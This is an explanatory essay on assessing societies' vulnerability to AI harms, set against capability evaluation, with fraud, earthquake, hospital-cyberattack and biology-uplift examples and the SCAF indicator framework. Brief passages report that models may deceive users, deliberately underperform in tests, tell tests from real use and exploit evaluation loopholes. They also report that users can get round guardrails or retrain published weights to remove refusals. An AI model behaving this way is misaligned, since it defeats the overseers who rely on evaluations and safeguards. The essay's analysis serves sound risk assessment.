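# Assessing Vulnerability to Harm from Advanced AI, and How It Differs from Capability Evaluation

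## What a vulnerability assessment looks at

A vulnerability assessment is a structured judgement of how badly a specified harm would hurt a group of people, an institution or a country, and how well they would cope. In work on AI, it is used alongside capability evaluation, which tests what a model or system can do under given conditions. This work mostly concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task rather than one fixed function. The vocabulary comes from research on natural disasters, where researchers have long had to explain why events of similar size cause very different amounts of damage.

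Suppose fraudsters use the same AI tool to write messages to people in two towns. In each town, 10,000 people receive a message that imitates a relative or a builder asking for money, and 50 of them each order a €4,000 transfer. The first town's bank telephones customers before releasing a payment of that size, and 45 of the 50 realise during the call what has happened and cancel. The second town's bank pays at once. The first town loses €20,000 and the second loses €200,000. Any test of how convincing the messages are would give the tool the same score in both towns, since 50 people in each believed them.

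### The terms, applied to the two towns

Disaster researchers have a term for each part of this story. The terms below are all in the list of disaster terms that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in February 2017, except adaptive capacity, which comes from the wider literature on resilience.

| Term | Meaning | In the two towns |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An event or activity that could cause harm | The fraud campaign and the tool behind it |
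| Exposure | The people, assets and institutions that a hazard can reach | The 10,000 account holders in each town, and their savings |
| Vulnerability | The conditions that make those exposed more likely to suffer harm, or to suffer worse harm, when the hazard arrives | A bank that releases large payments without a check |
| Coping capacity | The resources and systems that absorb a shock and restore normal life soon after it | A fraud desk that can freeze the receiving account the same afternoon; a fund that repays victims |
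| Adaptive capacity | The ability to lower future risk through longer-term changes in policy, infrastructure and skills | The bank's ability to rewrite its payment rules and retrain its staff after the first wave |
| Resilience | The ability of a social system to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks | How well the town as a whole blocks the fraud, bears the loss, recovers and changes |

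The towns match on hazard and exposure, so the tenfold gap in losses comes from the telephone call alone. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, write the relation as Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. They call the equation notional, and the multiplication sign means only that the components interact. The equation helps show where someone could intervene. In their example, the operator of a chemical plant can switch to less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build far from where people live (exposure) or give the workers protective clothing (vulnerability). For the towns, the equivalent steps would be a tool that refuses to write such messages, savings accounts that do not allow same-day transfers, and the telephone call. Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a version that divides the product by the ability to cope. In that version, risk grows without limit as the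 ability to cope approaches zero, which they think could be the situation of people who had lost control of a strong AI system.

The boundary between vulnerability and coping capacity is less clear than the table suggests. A telephone check makes customers less susceptible to fraud, but it also works like an emergency service, because it operates after the message has arrived and the victim has believed it. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, a set of indicators for countries, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if nobody responded at all. This would have separated the two concepts cleanly, but they dropped the idea because it would be hard to put into practice, since nobody observes a society that does not respond. For the assessor, the overlap mostly creates a risk of double counting, because entering the telephone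 check under both headings credits the town twice.

### Where the scheme comes from

Until the mid-1970s, many people thought of disasters as accidents of nature. Faas (2016) traces the vulnerability framework to the need to explain why disasters were so much worse in the developing world than in the developed world, a pattern that chance could not plausibly explain. In 1976 the geographers Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner published an article calling for taking the "naturalness" out of natural disasters. The UN's disaster relief office, UNDRO, tried out a "composite vulnerability analysis" on Metro Manila in 1977, and in 1979 it convened scientists and planners to review its work on the method.

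The definition now in general use comes from that office's successor, the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines the term as physical, social, economic or environmental conditions that "increase the susceptibility of an individual, a community, assets or systems" to the effects of a hazard. People can change these conditions, and the definition covers institutions and systems as well as individuals.

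Earthquakes illustrate the idea, because many of the deaths they cause come from collapsing buildings. In *Corruption kills*, Ambraseys and Bilham (2011) compare two magnitude 7 earthquakes. One, in New Zealand, killed nobody. Estimates of the deaths from the other, in Haiti in 2010, range from fewer than 85,000, which they consider probably accurate, to 300,000. RFE/RL (2004) reported a similar pair. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake levelled the Iranian city of Bam in December 2003, with an official toll of more than 26,000, while one of similar strength in California four days earlier killed two people. Ali Reza Khaloo, a professor of structural engineering in Tehran, attributed the difference to construction quality.

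Pairs like these are weaker evidence than they seem, because magnitude measures an earthquake at its source, not the shaking at a particular place, and a city at the epicentre has far more people exposed than open country does. Ambraseys and Bilham list population density, season and time of day among the factors that affect the death toll. They say an earthquake on a winter night is likely to kill two to five times as many people as one on a summer morning. RFE/RL's report partly addresses density by also citing the 1994 earthquake in California's densely populated San Fernando Valley, which killed 57.

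Ambraseys and Bilham's statistics are stronger evidence than the pairs. They compared three decades of earthquake deaths with national income and perceived corruption, and found that about 83% of deaths from collapsing buildings occurred in countries more corrupt than expected for their income. They concede that the correlation does not separate the effect of corruption from that of poverty, and that the figures have no predictive value. Two points from their analysis also apply to other hazards. First, deaths depend on how corrupt a country was when its buildings went up rather than when the earthquake struck, so vulnerability can build up unnoticed for decades. Second, a country can do well on national averages and still have many dangerous old buildings. Japan is rich and has little corruption, but many people died in Kobe, which Ambraseys and Bilham attribute to buildings that predated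 the earthquake code.

The analogy between earthquakes and AI is most limited for misuse, because people who misuse AI can look for weak targets. Fraudsters learn which bank telephones its customers and target the other town instead. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "threat" to mean a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. When an adversary chooses targets, the components are no longer independent, because a known weakness attracts more attacks and a defence in one town may move some of the harm to the next.

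### Carrying the analysis over to AI

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers by risk. It prohibits those with unacceptable risk, such as systems for social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as systems for predictive justice. Chatbots must meet transparency rules, and spam filters fall under codes of conduct. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) argue that the Act's definition of risk, the probability of a harm combined with its severity, gives too little information to assess a risk and then reduce it. They propose to supplement the definition by splitting each risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, as disaster researchers do, and asking which component contributes most to the risk.

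Their examples differ in which component causes the most concern. A system that detects skin cancer may be more accurate than a doctor, but a missed diagnosis can kill, so the main concern is the hazard. A recommender system, the software that picks which videos or products a person sees next, does little harm on any one occasion. The main concern is exposure, because it reaches practically every user of the largest platforms and so raises worries about privacy, addiction and manipulation on a massive scale. Social robots in care homes, or in classrooms with autistic children, mostly make social errors such as misreading an emotion, and they work in small, controlled settings. They are worrying because the people they deal with are vulnerable. Zanotti and colleagues add that there is no risk unless all three components are present, and that the components interact. For example, a recommender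 that exploits its users' weaknesses to sell them things involves both exposure and vulnerability.

A product's tier determines how strictly the law will treat it. Splitting the risk into components can help a company decide what to do about the product, because each component has its own remedies: keeping the system out of certain settings, releasing it to few people at first, or protecting the people it could hurt most.

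Assessing vulnerability separately from hazard helps most with general-purpose systems. A large language model can be used in medicine, finance, coding or education, and also in fraud. Its makers cannot list every use beforehand, and nobody can reduce a hazard that has not been specified. Limiting the first users is attractive in principle, but Zanotti and colleagues point out that a small, safe trial would miss some risks, since these may appear only when a whole society uses the system. Vulnerability is easier to examine early. For example, before anyone knows which tool will be used to exploit the weakness, a bank can find out that it releases large payments without checking them.

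Their article is conceptual and measures nothing, and they rely on their own judgment to decide which component dominates in each example. Vulnerability is its least developed part. For general-purpose AI, they say which groups to put first (older people, children and people who use AI in settings such as education) but little about how to make any of them less susceptible. In a footnote they question whether these classic groups are still the right ones for AI, which is a fair doubt. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), which uses a similar scheme with "response" as a fourth component, gives ethnicity, economic conditions and education as examples of attributes that may make people susceptible. Such attributes would not have distinguished the two towns, because even if their residents were alike in every respect, the decisive condition would still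 be a rule in one bank's payments department.

### Two meanings of the phrase

In computer security, "vulnerability assessment" has the older and narrower meaning of a search for flaws in software or a network, so that someone can fix them before an attacker finds them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research on general-purpose AI written with guidance from over 100 experts. Its glossary defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system that a malicious actor could exploit. Its table of resilience measures separates ways to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to a shock. The table lists "regular vulnerability assessments" as a way to resist AI-enabled cyberattacks, along with multi-factor authentication.

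Bengio and colleagues write that understanding the "baseline characteristics of societies", and how prepared societies are, can help people design and test resilience measures. The characteristics they name include digital infrastructure, technological literacy, institutional capacity and cultural norms. Studying these is a vulnerability assessment as the term is used for disasters, though Bengio and colleagues do not call it one.

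In the security sense, vulnerability can also mean a flaw in the AI system itself. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment* (2023), a survey of frameworks for assessing AI risk, counts people and property as exposed but treats vulnerability as a characteristic of the AI system. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the word both to chemical workers without protective clothing and to AI systems that fail under attack or in unusual situations.

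A finding usually shows which kind of assessment produced it. "This version of the payment server accepts forged requests" describes a software flaw, which a patch would fix. "This bank releases large payments without asking anyone" would be true even if the software had no flaws, and fixing it means changing how people work. A hospital has both kinds of problem if it runs an unpatched server and nobody there has time to install the patch. The methods for judging countries, companies, workers and users cover problems like the bank's payment practice and the hospital's lack of staff time.

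### Whose vulnerability, and to what

A vulnerability assessment can cover anything from a country to a single user. Gandhi and colleagues built their framework for countries and say it could also fit regions, cities or sectors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the judgements of 272 experts to rate 14 sectors and seven kinds of actor on a scale from "not vulnerable" to "extremely vulnerable". *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) looks at companies, but it scores their contribution to society's resilience, not their own weakness. Someone assessing a workforce might ask how easily its members could find other jobs if AI took over their tasks. For a single user, the question might be whether an ill or isolated person would come to harm by following a chatbot's advice.

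The result of an assessment depends on the unit it examines, such as a town or a person. The town whose bank phones customers to confirm payments looks well protected as a whole, but five residents took the call, told the bank to go ahead and lost €4,000 each.

An assessment also needs to specify the harm. The United Nations list describes estimating risk by combining exposure with the vulnerability and capacity of the exposed people and assets in relation to a particular hazard. The telephone check protects against fraudulent transfers, but not against an AI tool that helps intruders break into the bank's servers. In an attack on the telephone network, the check makes the bank more vulnerable, because the bank cannot make payments if it cannot call. The 272 experts' ratings are therefore separate for each of 24 risks. Gandhi and colleagues likewise suggest reliance on digital services as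 an indicator for cyberattacks, and population health and density, among others, for chemical and biological harms. A sparsely populated country with healthy people and nearly all of its public services online would look safe by the chemical and biological indicators but exposed by the cyberattack indicator.

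## How it differs from capability evaluation and from risk assessment

A risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, using both capability evaluations and vulnerability assessments. CyBOK's *Risk Management Governance*, part of a reference guide to cyber security, divides risk assessment into three tasks: identifying the hazard, assessing exposure, vulnerability or both, and estimating risk from likelihood and severity. A vulnerability assessment can also be useful on its own, for example to a health ministry deciding which hospitals should get better backups first.

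| | Capability evaluation | Vulnerability assessment | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | An AI model or system | The people, institutions or country that a named harm would reach | The whole path from the AI system to the harm |
| Evidence | Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour | Official statistics, international indices, questionnaires, expert judgement | Both of these, plus incident records and estimates of how often anyone will try |
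| Form of the result | A score, or a finding that the system has or has not reached a stated level | A score, or a label such as "high readiness" | A likelihood paired with a severity, as a category, a range or a probability distribution |
| Who holds the data | Mainly the developer | Governments, hospitals, banks, employers | No single organisation |
| What makes the result go out of date | A new version of the model, new tools for it, better ways of prompting it | A change in defences or services, or a new kind of attack | Any of these, or a change in what attackers want |

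Different organisations hold the data these assessments need. A developer can run a capability evaluation in its own offices, but it cannot find out there how many hospitals install security updates on time. For a trial assessment of Australia, Gandhi and colleagues had to combine government publications, international indices and academic studies, and they found up-to-date figures hard to get. A health ministry can survey its hospitals but depends on developers for access to their models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds little agreement on how deep outside testers' access should be. A risk assessor needs both sets of data, as well as information on how people use AI systems once they are on sale, and developers disclose only part of that information.

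### Tests of tendencies and of safeguards

Besides a model's capabilities, developers test its tendencies, such as whether it deceives users or deliberately underperforms in a test, and its safeguards, such as whether a filter stops dangerous answers. Ziosi and colleagues separate capabilities from tendencies, from the tools and access a system has, and from the context of use when they list sources of risk. But when they describe what developers do in practice, they count tests of tendencies and exploitable weaknesses as capability assessment. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) likewise places output filters at the level of capability.

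This grouping makes sense because all of these tests describe the AI system, and their results go out of date when the developer changes it. One way to classify a finding is to ask whether it would still matter if the developer withdrew the model. For example, a finding about a bank's payment checks would still matter, but a finding that the model refuses 98 of 100 requests to write fraudulent messages would not.

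Safeguards are the harder case because they are defences too. A model's refusal to write the message can stop the fraud in the two towns, and so can the bank's telephone call. But the refusal only stops people who use that model. A fraudster can switch to another one or, if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), retrain it not to refuse. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) judged in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that users could get round or reverse virtually all such guardrails at the time. The telephone call works whichever tool wrote the message. An assessor who counted the refusal among the town's defences would overrate them and have to revise the rating each time a new model came out.

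### The difference in numbers

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method for estimating losses from cyberattacks, can make the difference exact, although it gives the word "vulnerability" a meaning of its own. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, the standard that defines FAIR's terms, makes vulnerability the probability that an attempt to cause harm turns into a loss. An attempt succeeds when the attacker's capability, C, exceeds the defender's resistance, R:

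V = P(C > R)

"Success probability" is a clearer name for V than "vulnerability". The FAIR Institute's *Threat Capability and Resistance Strength* notes that V is not the kind of flaw that "vulnerability" usually means in computer security.

The Open Group gives two ways to estimate V. An analyst can calculate the fraction of past attempts that succeeded, or estimate capability and resistance separately and work out how often capability exceeds resistance. Only the second method works for an unreleased AI model, because there are no past attempts to count.

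In a hypothetical example, attackers who target hospitals have a skill of 40 on a 100-point scale, and a new AI model raises it to 60. Each hospital's resistance is scored on the same scale, and an attack succeeds if the attackers' skill is higher than the hospital's resistance.

| Invented figures | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' skill, before and after the model | 40, then 60 | 40, then 60 |
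| Hospitals with resistance below the attackers' skill, before | 10% | 2% |
| Hospitals with resistance below the attackers' skill, after | 35% | 8% |
| Rise in success probability against a randomly chosen hospital | 25 percentage points | 6 percentage points |

A capability evaluator would report the same 20-point gain for both countries, since the model is the same. Let F(s) be the share of a country's hospitals whose resistance is below s, so that the success probability is F(s). The capability evaluator measures s but not F, which the vulnerability assessor estimates. The model raises the success probability by F(60) − F(40), the share of hospitals with resistance between 40 and 60, and calculating that rise requires both s and F.

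Whether the increase is reported as a difference or a ratio also matters. The model makes an additional quarter of all hospitals vulnerable to a successful attack in country A, but only about one in seventeen in country B. The ratios alone would suggest a larger effect in B, the better defended country, because the success probability rises fourfold there and 3.5-fold in A.

A risk assessor would also need the number of attempts and the cost of each success. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year in each country, and a successful attack costs €1 million in A but €5 million in B, where hospitals take much longer to restore their records. Before the model, each country loses €10 million a year. Afterwards, A loses €35 million and B loses €40 million, even though B's hospitals are much harder to break into. FAIR counts slow recovery under the size of the loss, so its "vulnerability" excludes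 it, while a vulnerability assessment in the disaster researchers' sense usually includes it.

The calculation holds the number of attempts fixed, so it probably understates the risk the model adds. In The Open Group's scheme, whether an attacker acts depends partly on how much effort the attack seems to need. A model that makes attacks easier would therefore probably lead to more attempts as well as more successes.

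### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Many developers of the most advanced models use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds use "capabilities as a proxy for risk". They contrast them with rules in older industries, such as the US aviation rule that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. That rule limits how often a harm may occur, whereas a capability threshold mostly indicates that a harm is possible and often leaves out outside factors such as who might attempt it. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that developers find it harder to justify a given safeguard or decide how strong it should be, because they have not tied the threshold to a concrete account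 of how harm would happen.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, similarly describes capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves", since harm also depends on what attackers do and how well their targets can resist. A benchmark can indicate that an ability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. Assessors who leave out these factors can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

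The hospital example shows why the argument is logically sound. Its practical importance is less clear because neither paper measures how well capability scores have predicted harm so far. Some of the Jackson team also helped develop the two risk-modelling methods that their paper compares, so they have a stake in the alternative.

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this complaint in 2023, before either paper appeared. They divided safety evaluation into three layers: what the system can do, what happens when people use it, and what it does to wider systems such as the economy or the news media. They called capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". In their example of misinformation, testers can measure how often a model makes false statements, but whether people are misled depends on who uses the model and whether the product labels its output. Whether the public's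 shared knowledge suffers depends partly on whether the country has institutions that check facts. They collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023, found that most tested only capability, and called the shortage of the other two kinds the "context gap".

Their count is three years old, and they did not claim it was complete. But in April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still found that many companies' safety frameworks focus on capabilities and tendencies, and cover the setting in which people use a model less systematically. Vulnerability assessment fills only part of this gap, because much of the third layer concerns effects that appear once a system is in wide use, such as a loss of trust in the media. A vulnerability assessor asks beforehand whether a country has the fact-checkers to limit such an effect.

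### The case for measuring capability first

Developers have good reasons to start with capability, since they can measure it before release, when there are no incidents to study, and can act on the result. A developer can delay a model, restrict access or add safeguards, but it cannot hire security staff for hospitals. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

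The usual alternative is to estimate likelihood, which is hard for the worst harms. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes involve debatable assumptions and tend to give a very broad range, when a decision-maker needs a clear threshold. They accept capability as an "(imperfect)" proxy, to be used alongside other criteria, because measuring it avoids this extra uncertainty. Raman, Madkour and Jackson worked on both this paper and the 2026 one that criticises capability-centred evaluation. The two positions are compatible, since capability can be a reasonable first thing to measure without being enough on its own.

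Both advantages have limits. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If testers give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will, the score also understates what the model can do. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights people have already downloaded.

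### What a capability threshold assumes

Every capability threshold depends on an assumption about how well defended the world is, which developers seldom state. Suppose the governments of countries A and B will both accept a success probability of at most 10%. In A, attackers reach that limit at a skill of 40. In B, their skill could rise above 60 before they reach it, since only 8% of hospitals there have resistance below 60. A developer that sells one model in both countries and sets its threshold at 60 has in effect assumed, possibly without examining any hospitals, that all of them are like those in B.

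Raman and colleagues argue that evaluations used for setting thresholds do not replace estimates of risk and can instead "encode risk tolerances in more implicit ways". The wording of thresholds makes this easy to miss. For example, Jackson and colleagues say that the phrase "meaningful uplift", used to describe help with biological weapons, identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently. Whether help is meaningful depends on the obstacles that remain for the person who receives it. The same amount of help leads to less expected harm where suppliers check their customers carefully and health services detect outbreaks early.

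A threshold can therefore become wrong while the model stays the same. If country A's hospitals cut their security staff and the share with resistance below 40 rose from 10% to 20%, a model that had been barely acceptable would become unacceptable. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should add a safety margin to their thresholds, and this margin could in principle absorb such a change. But the example reasons Ziosi and colleagues give for the margin all concern the AI system: it may improve after the assessment, testers may fail to draw out its full abilities, or users may get round its safeguards. They add that developers often leave out the margin.

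Some developers avoid setting an absolute limit on risk by estimating marginal risk, which is how much risk a new model adds compared with some baseline. If the baseline is a competitor's latest model, each release can look harmless while the total risk grows. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to boiling a frog. Developers who take this approach also implicitly assume that the world's defences can cope with the models already available.

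### Uplift studies

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. It is an intermediate case because it tests a model together with its users but leaves out the society around them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Seventy-six could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. Participants worked on five tasks without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers registered the trial in advance, and the staff who assessed the results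 did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did, a difference well within chance. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and its members tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both a small disadvantage and more than a doubling.

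The result is weaker evidence of safety than the headline figures suggest. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. It also tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

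The trial's results depended on the participants as well as the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. More skilled users of the same models might have done better. One of those models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's researchers (METR, 2026). An evaluator with only that score might have expected a large benefit for novices.

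The trial also did not measure society's defences. The organisers provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and deliberately excluded the work of obtaining either. No supplier could refuse an order, no police force investigated and no health service had to respond. The completion rates would have been the same whether the country had excellent disease surveillance or none. In the hospital example, an uplift trial would estimate how far attackers' skill rises more realistically than a benchmark would, but it would provide no information about the hospitals.

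Results also vary widely with the task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, contrasts the laboratory trial with a computer-based one in which novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human studies since 2023 of how much AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Several found no significant uplift, while one found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for its Claude Sonnet 4. Ratios from written exercises and laboratory trials measure different quantities, so a threshold of "twofold uplift" means little unless the developer also names the task.

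Even a large, well-measured uplift would not translate directly into risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This implies that they expected other obstacles to offset much of the effect. Their predictions are opinions rather than measurements, and they had forecast the trial itself poorly, expecting completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

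Developers now use uplift trials in release decisions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices drew up plans on paper with either a version of the Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. The developer used the result as one input to its estimate of marginal risk. It acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant but still concluded that neither model offers material help to novices. A small trial without a significant result cannot establish that, and comparing two AI models does not by itself show how either compares with no AI at all.

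### When a new capability weakens an old defence

So far the hospitals' resistance has stayed fixed while the attackers' skill rose. Real defences depend more on the hazard. For example, if a bank identifies its customers by voice over the telephone, an assessor might reasonably rate the check as sound until a tool that imitates voices from a short recording becomes cheap. The bank is then more vulnerable, even though its staff, rules and equipment are the same.

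The Open Group allows for this by making vulnerability relative to the type of force. The weight a rope can hold is irrelevant if someone sets fire to it. In the hospital example, the model gave attackers more of a skill they already had, so an assessor who knew F could read off the new success probability. A voice-imitation tool is more like the fire because it needs a new F. Nobody may have estimated one, and an assessor couldn't tell from the old F that it no longer applies.

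FAIR's scales have a related weakness. The Open Group ranks attackers by percentile and rates a defence by the percentage of attackers it would stop, so a password at the 80th percentile stops about 80% of them. If AI makes every attacker more skilled, the same password stops fewer and its rating falls, even though the password hasn't changed. The hospital example avoids this problem by assuming a fixed scale of skill, but The Open Group concedes that security controls have no baseline as well defined as the pounds per square inch used for rope. Jackson and colleagues add that FAIR and similar frameworks assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics, and cannot model capabilities that change quickly.

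The results of capability evaluation also depend on the tools that testers give the model and, as the laboratory trial suggests, on who is using it. An evaluator who tests a chatbot with profiles of vulnerable users is partly studying the users. Weidinger and colleagues describe the boundaries between their layers as gradual and note that a single adversarial test can belong to two of them.

Given these objections, an assessor can't state how vulnerable a country or a hospital is without specifying a capability. "Ten per cent of country A's hospitals are vulnerable" is incomplete because it leaves out how skilled the attackers are. If the assessor reports that attackers with a skill of 40 would succeed against 10% of the hospitals, and attackers with a skill of 60 against 35%, the health ministry can work out what to expect when a developer reports that a new model has raised attackers' skill.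 If the developer instead reports a new kind of attack, the ministry has to assess its hospitals again.

Capability evaluation and vulnerability assessment still differ in what the assessor examines and in who can act on the finding. Only the developer can change the model before release, and only the hospital or its funders can change the hospital. Some findings about the hospital, especially those about coping capacity, will also remain valid through the release of many new models. A hospital that can treat patients from paper records for a week can do so whether its computers failed because of a skilled intruder, an AI agent or a flood.

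## Scoring countries and companies with indicators

A health ministry can ask one hospital how long it could treat patients from paper records, but someone assessing a whole country can't visit every hospital, bank and power station, so they usually work from indicators. An indicator is a measurable quantity that stands in for something that can't be measured directly. For example, the number of hospital beds per head is an indicator of a health system's capacity. Disaster researchers have built many sets of indicators, and the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (SCAF) by Gandhi and colleagues applies the approach to the risks of advanced AI. SCAF is a prototype that they tried on one country, Australia.

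### From a risk to a set of indicators

The assessor first chooses a risk. For the prototype, Gandhi and colleagues chose AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI-assisted chemical and biological attacks because the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* highlights both and developers already have capability thresholds for them. They considered adding loss of control over AI systems but found its definitions too undeveloped.

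The next step is to set out how the harm would come about, as a chain of events. In a cyberattack, for example, criminals might use an AI tool to find an unpatched flaw in a hospital's software. They break in and lock the patient records, and the hospital turns ambulances away. A national response team helps it restore the records from backups, and the health ministry later tightens its rules on patching. Each link suggests something to measure, such as how many hospitals depend on electronic records or how quickly they install patches. Gandhi and colleagues want causal chains to guide the choice of indicators, but they don't write out the chains for their own two risks, and they describe their selection as "indicative only". Without the chains, readers can't check why an indicator was included or whether an important link has none.

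The assessor then sorts the links into vulnerability (dependence on electronic records), coping capacity (the response team) and adaptive capacity (the new patching rules). In an earlier abstract of the same work, Gandhi and colleagues used the terms "resilience capital" and "transformation potential" alongside vulnerability. The later version treats transformation, meaning changes that permanently reshape a system, as part of adaptive capacity. An example is AI tools that find and repair software flaws on a large scale.

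Each category then needs indicators. The prototype includes these, among others:

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Use of the internet and online banking; share of businesses that have had a cyber incident | Hospital beds per head; infant mortality; population density; presence of extremist groups; availability of weapons materials and expertise |
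| Coping capacity | Incident response in government and critical infrastructure; number of security professionals; patch adoption rates | Health emergency plans; disease surveillance; stockpiles of medical supplies; first responders trained for such attacks |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future security staff; security standards for critical infrastructure; AI literacy; AI tools for defence | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term planning for health emergencies; citizens' preparedness |

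Other vulnerability indicators apply to both risks, including national income per head, tax revenue as a share of GDP, the impartiality of the public service, democracy, and peace.

The assessor can collect data by giving local officials a questionnaire, asking outside experts, using published statistics, or combining these methods. The choice affects how far anyone can trust the result. Lange, Lesher and Benoit (2024) warn in *New perspectives on measuring cybersecurity*, a report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that governments have an incentive to make themselves look better than they are when they expect their answers to feed an index that affects their reputation. Finally, the assessor reports the results as scores or as labels such as "high readiness".

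SCAF requires the assessor to specify a kind of attack, but not how capable the attackers are. A ministry therefore cannot use a completed SCAF to work out how many more hospitals a more capable model would put in danger. The ministry can still see where the country is relatively weak, which helps it decide what to improve first.

### Where the categories overlap

Hospital beds show how vulnerability and coping capacity overlap. The prototype counts beds as a vulnerability indicator because it treats a health system's ordinary capacity as a background condition, while it counts stockpiles and emergency services as coping capacity. But beds help only after people fall ill, so in an outbreak they help a country cope just as stockpiles do.

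Gandhi and colleagues rejected defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if nobody responded. That definition would have made clear that hospital beds belong under coping capacity, because treating patients is a response. Only conditions such as crowding and poor general health would have stayed under vulnerability. For a practical tool, though, categories that existing statistics can fill are probably better.

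The Australian trial lists the same score, 100% for communicating risks to the public, under both coping capacity and adaptive capacity. This does no harm in a table without a total, but an overall score would give Australia credit for it twice.

Some of the vulnerability indicators are also closer to measures of hazard. The presence of extremist groups and the availability of weapons materials affect how likely an attack is, not how badly it would hurt people. If an extremist group disbanded, the country's vulnerability score would improve even though its hospitals, stockpiles and laboratories had not changed. A risk assessor who combined that score with a separate estimate of the threat would count the group's disappearance twice.

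### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues picked Australia because they knew its AI policy and expected to find the data in public sources. Many of the health figures come from the Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries by how well prepared they are for outbreaks. The table shows a selection of the findings.

| Category | Measure | Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 | OECD average 4.6 |
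| | Infant deaths per 1,000 live births | 3.2 | OECD average 4.0 |
| | Businesses with ten or more staff reporting cyber incidents | 30.5% | OECD average 19.53% |
| | Internet penetration | 97.1% | None |
| Coping capacity | Disease surveillance and reporting (health security index) | 82.2% | 2nd in the world |
| | Health supply chains, including stockpiles (same index) | 61.1% | 15th |
| | Queensland hospitals surveyed that had trained for chemical or biological incidents in the past year | 2 of 6 | None |
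| | Software developers on GitHub, as a proxy for security professionals | 1.8 million | 19th |
| Adaptive capacity | Oversight of dual-use research and culture of responsible science (health security index) | 50% | 2nd |
| | Businesses reporting preventive cyber measures | 70% | None |
| | Government entities meeting required cyber practices | 15% | None |
| | Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Tier 1, "role-modelling" | Top tier |

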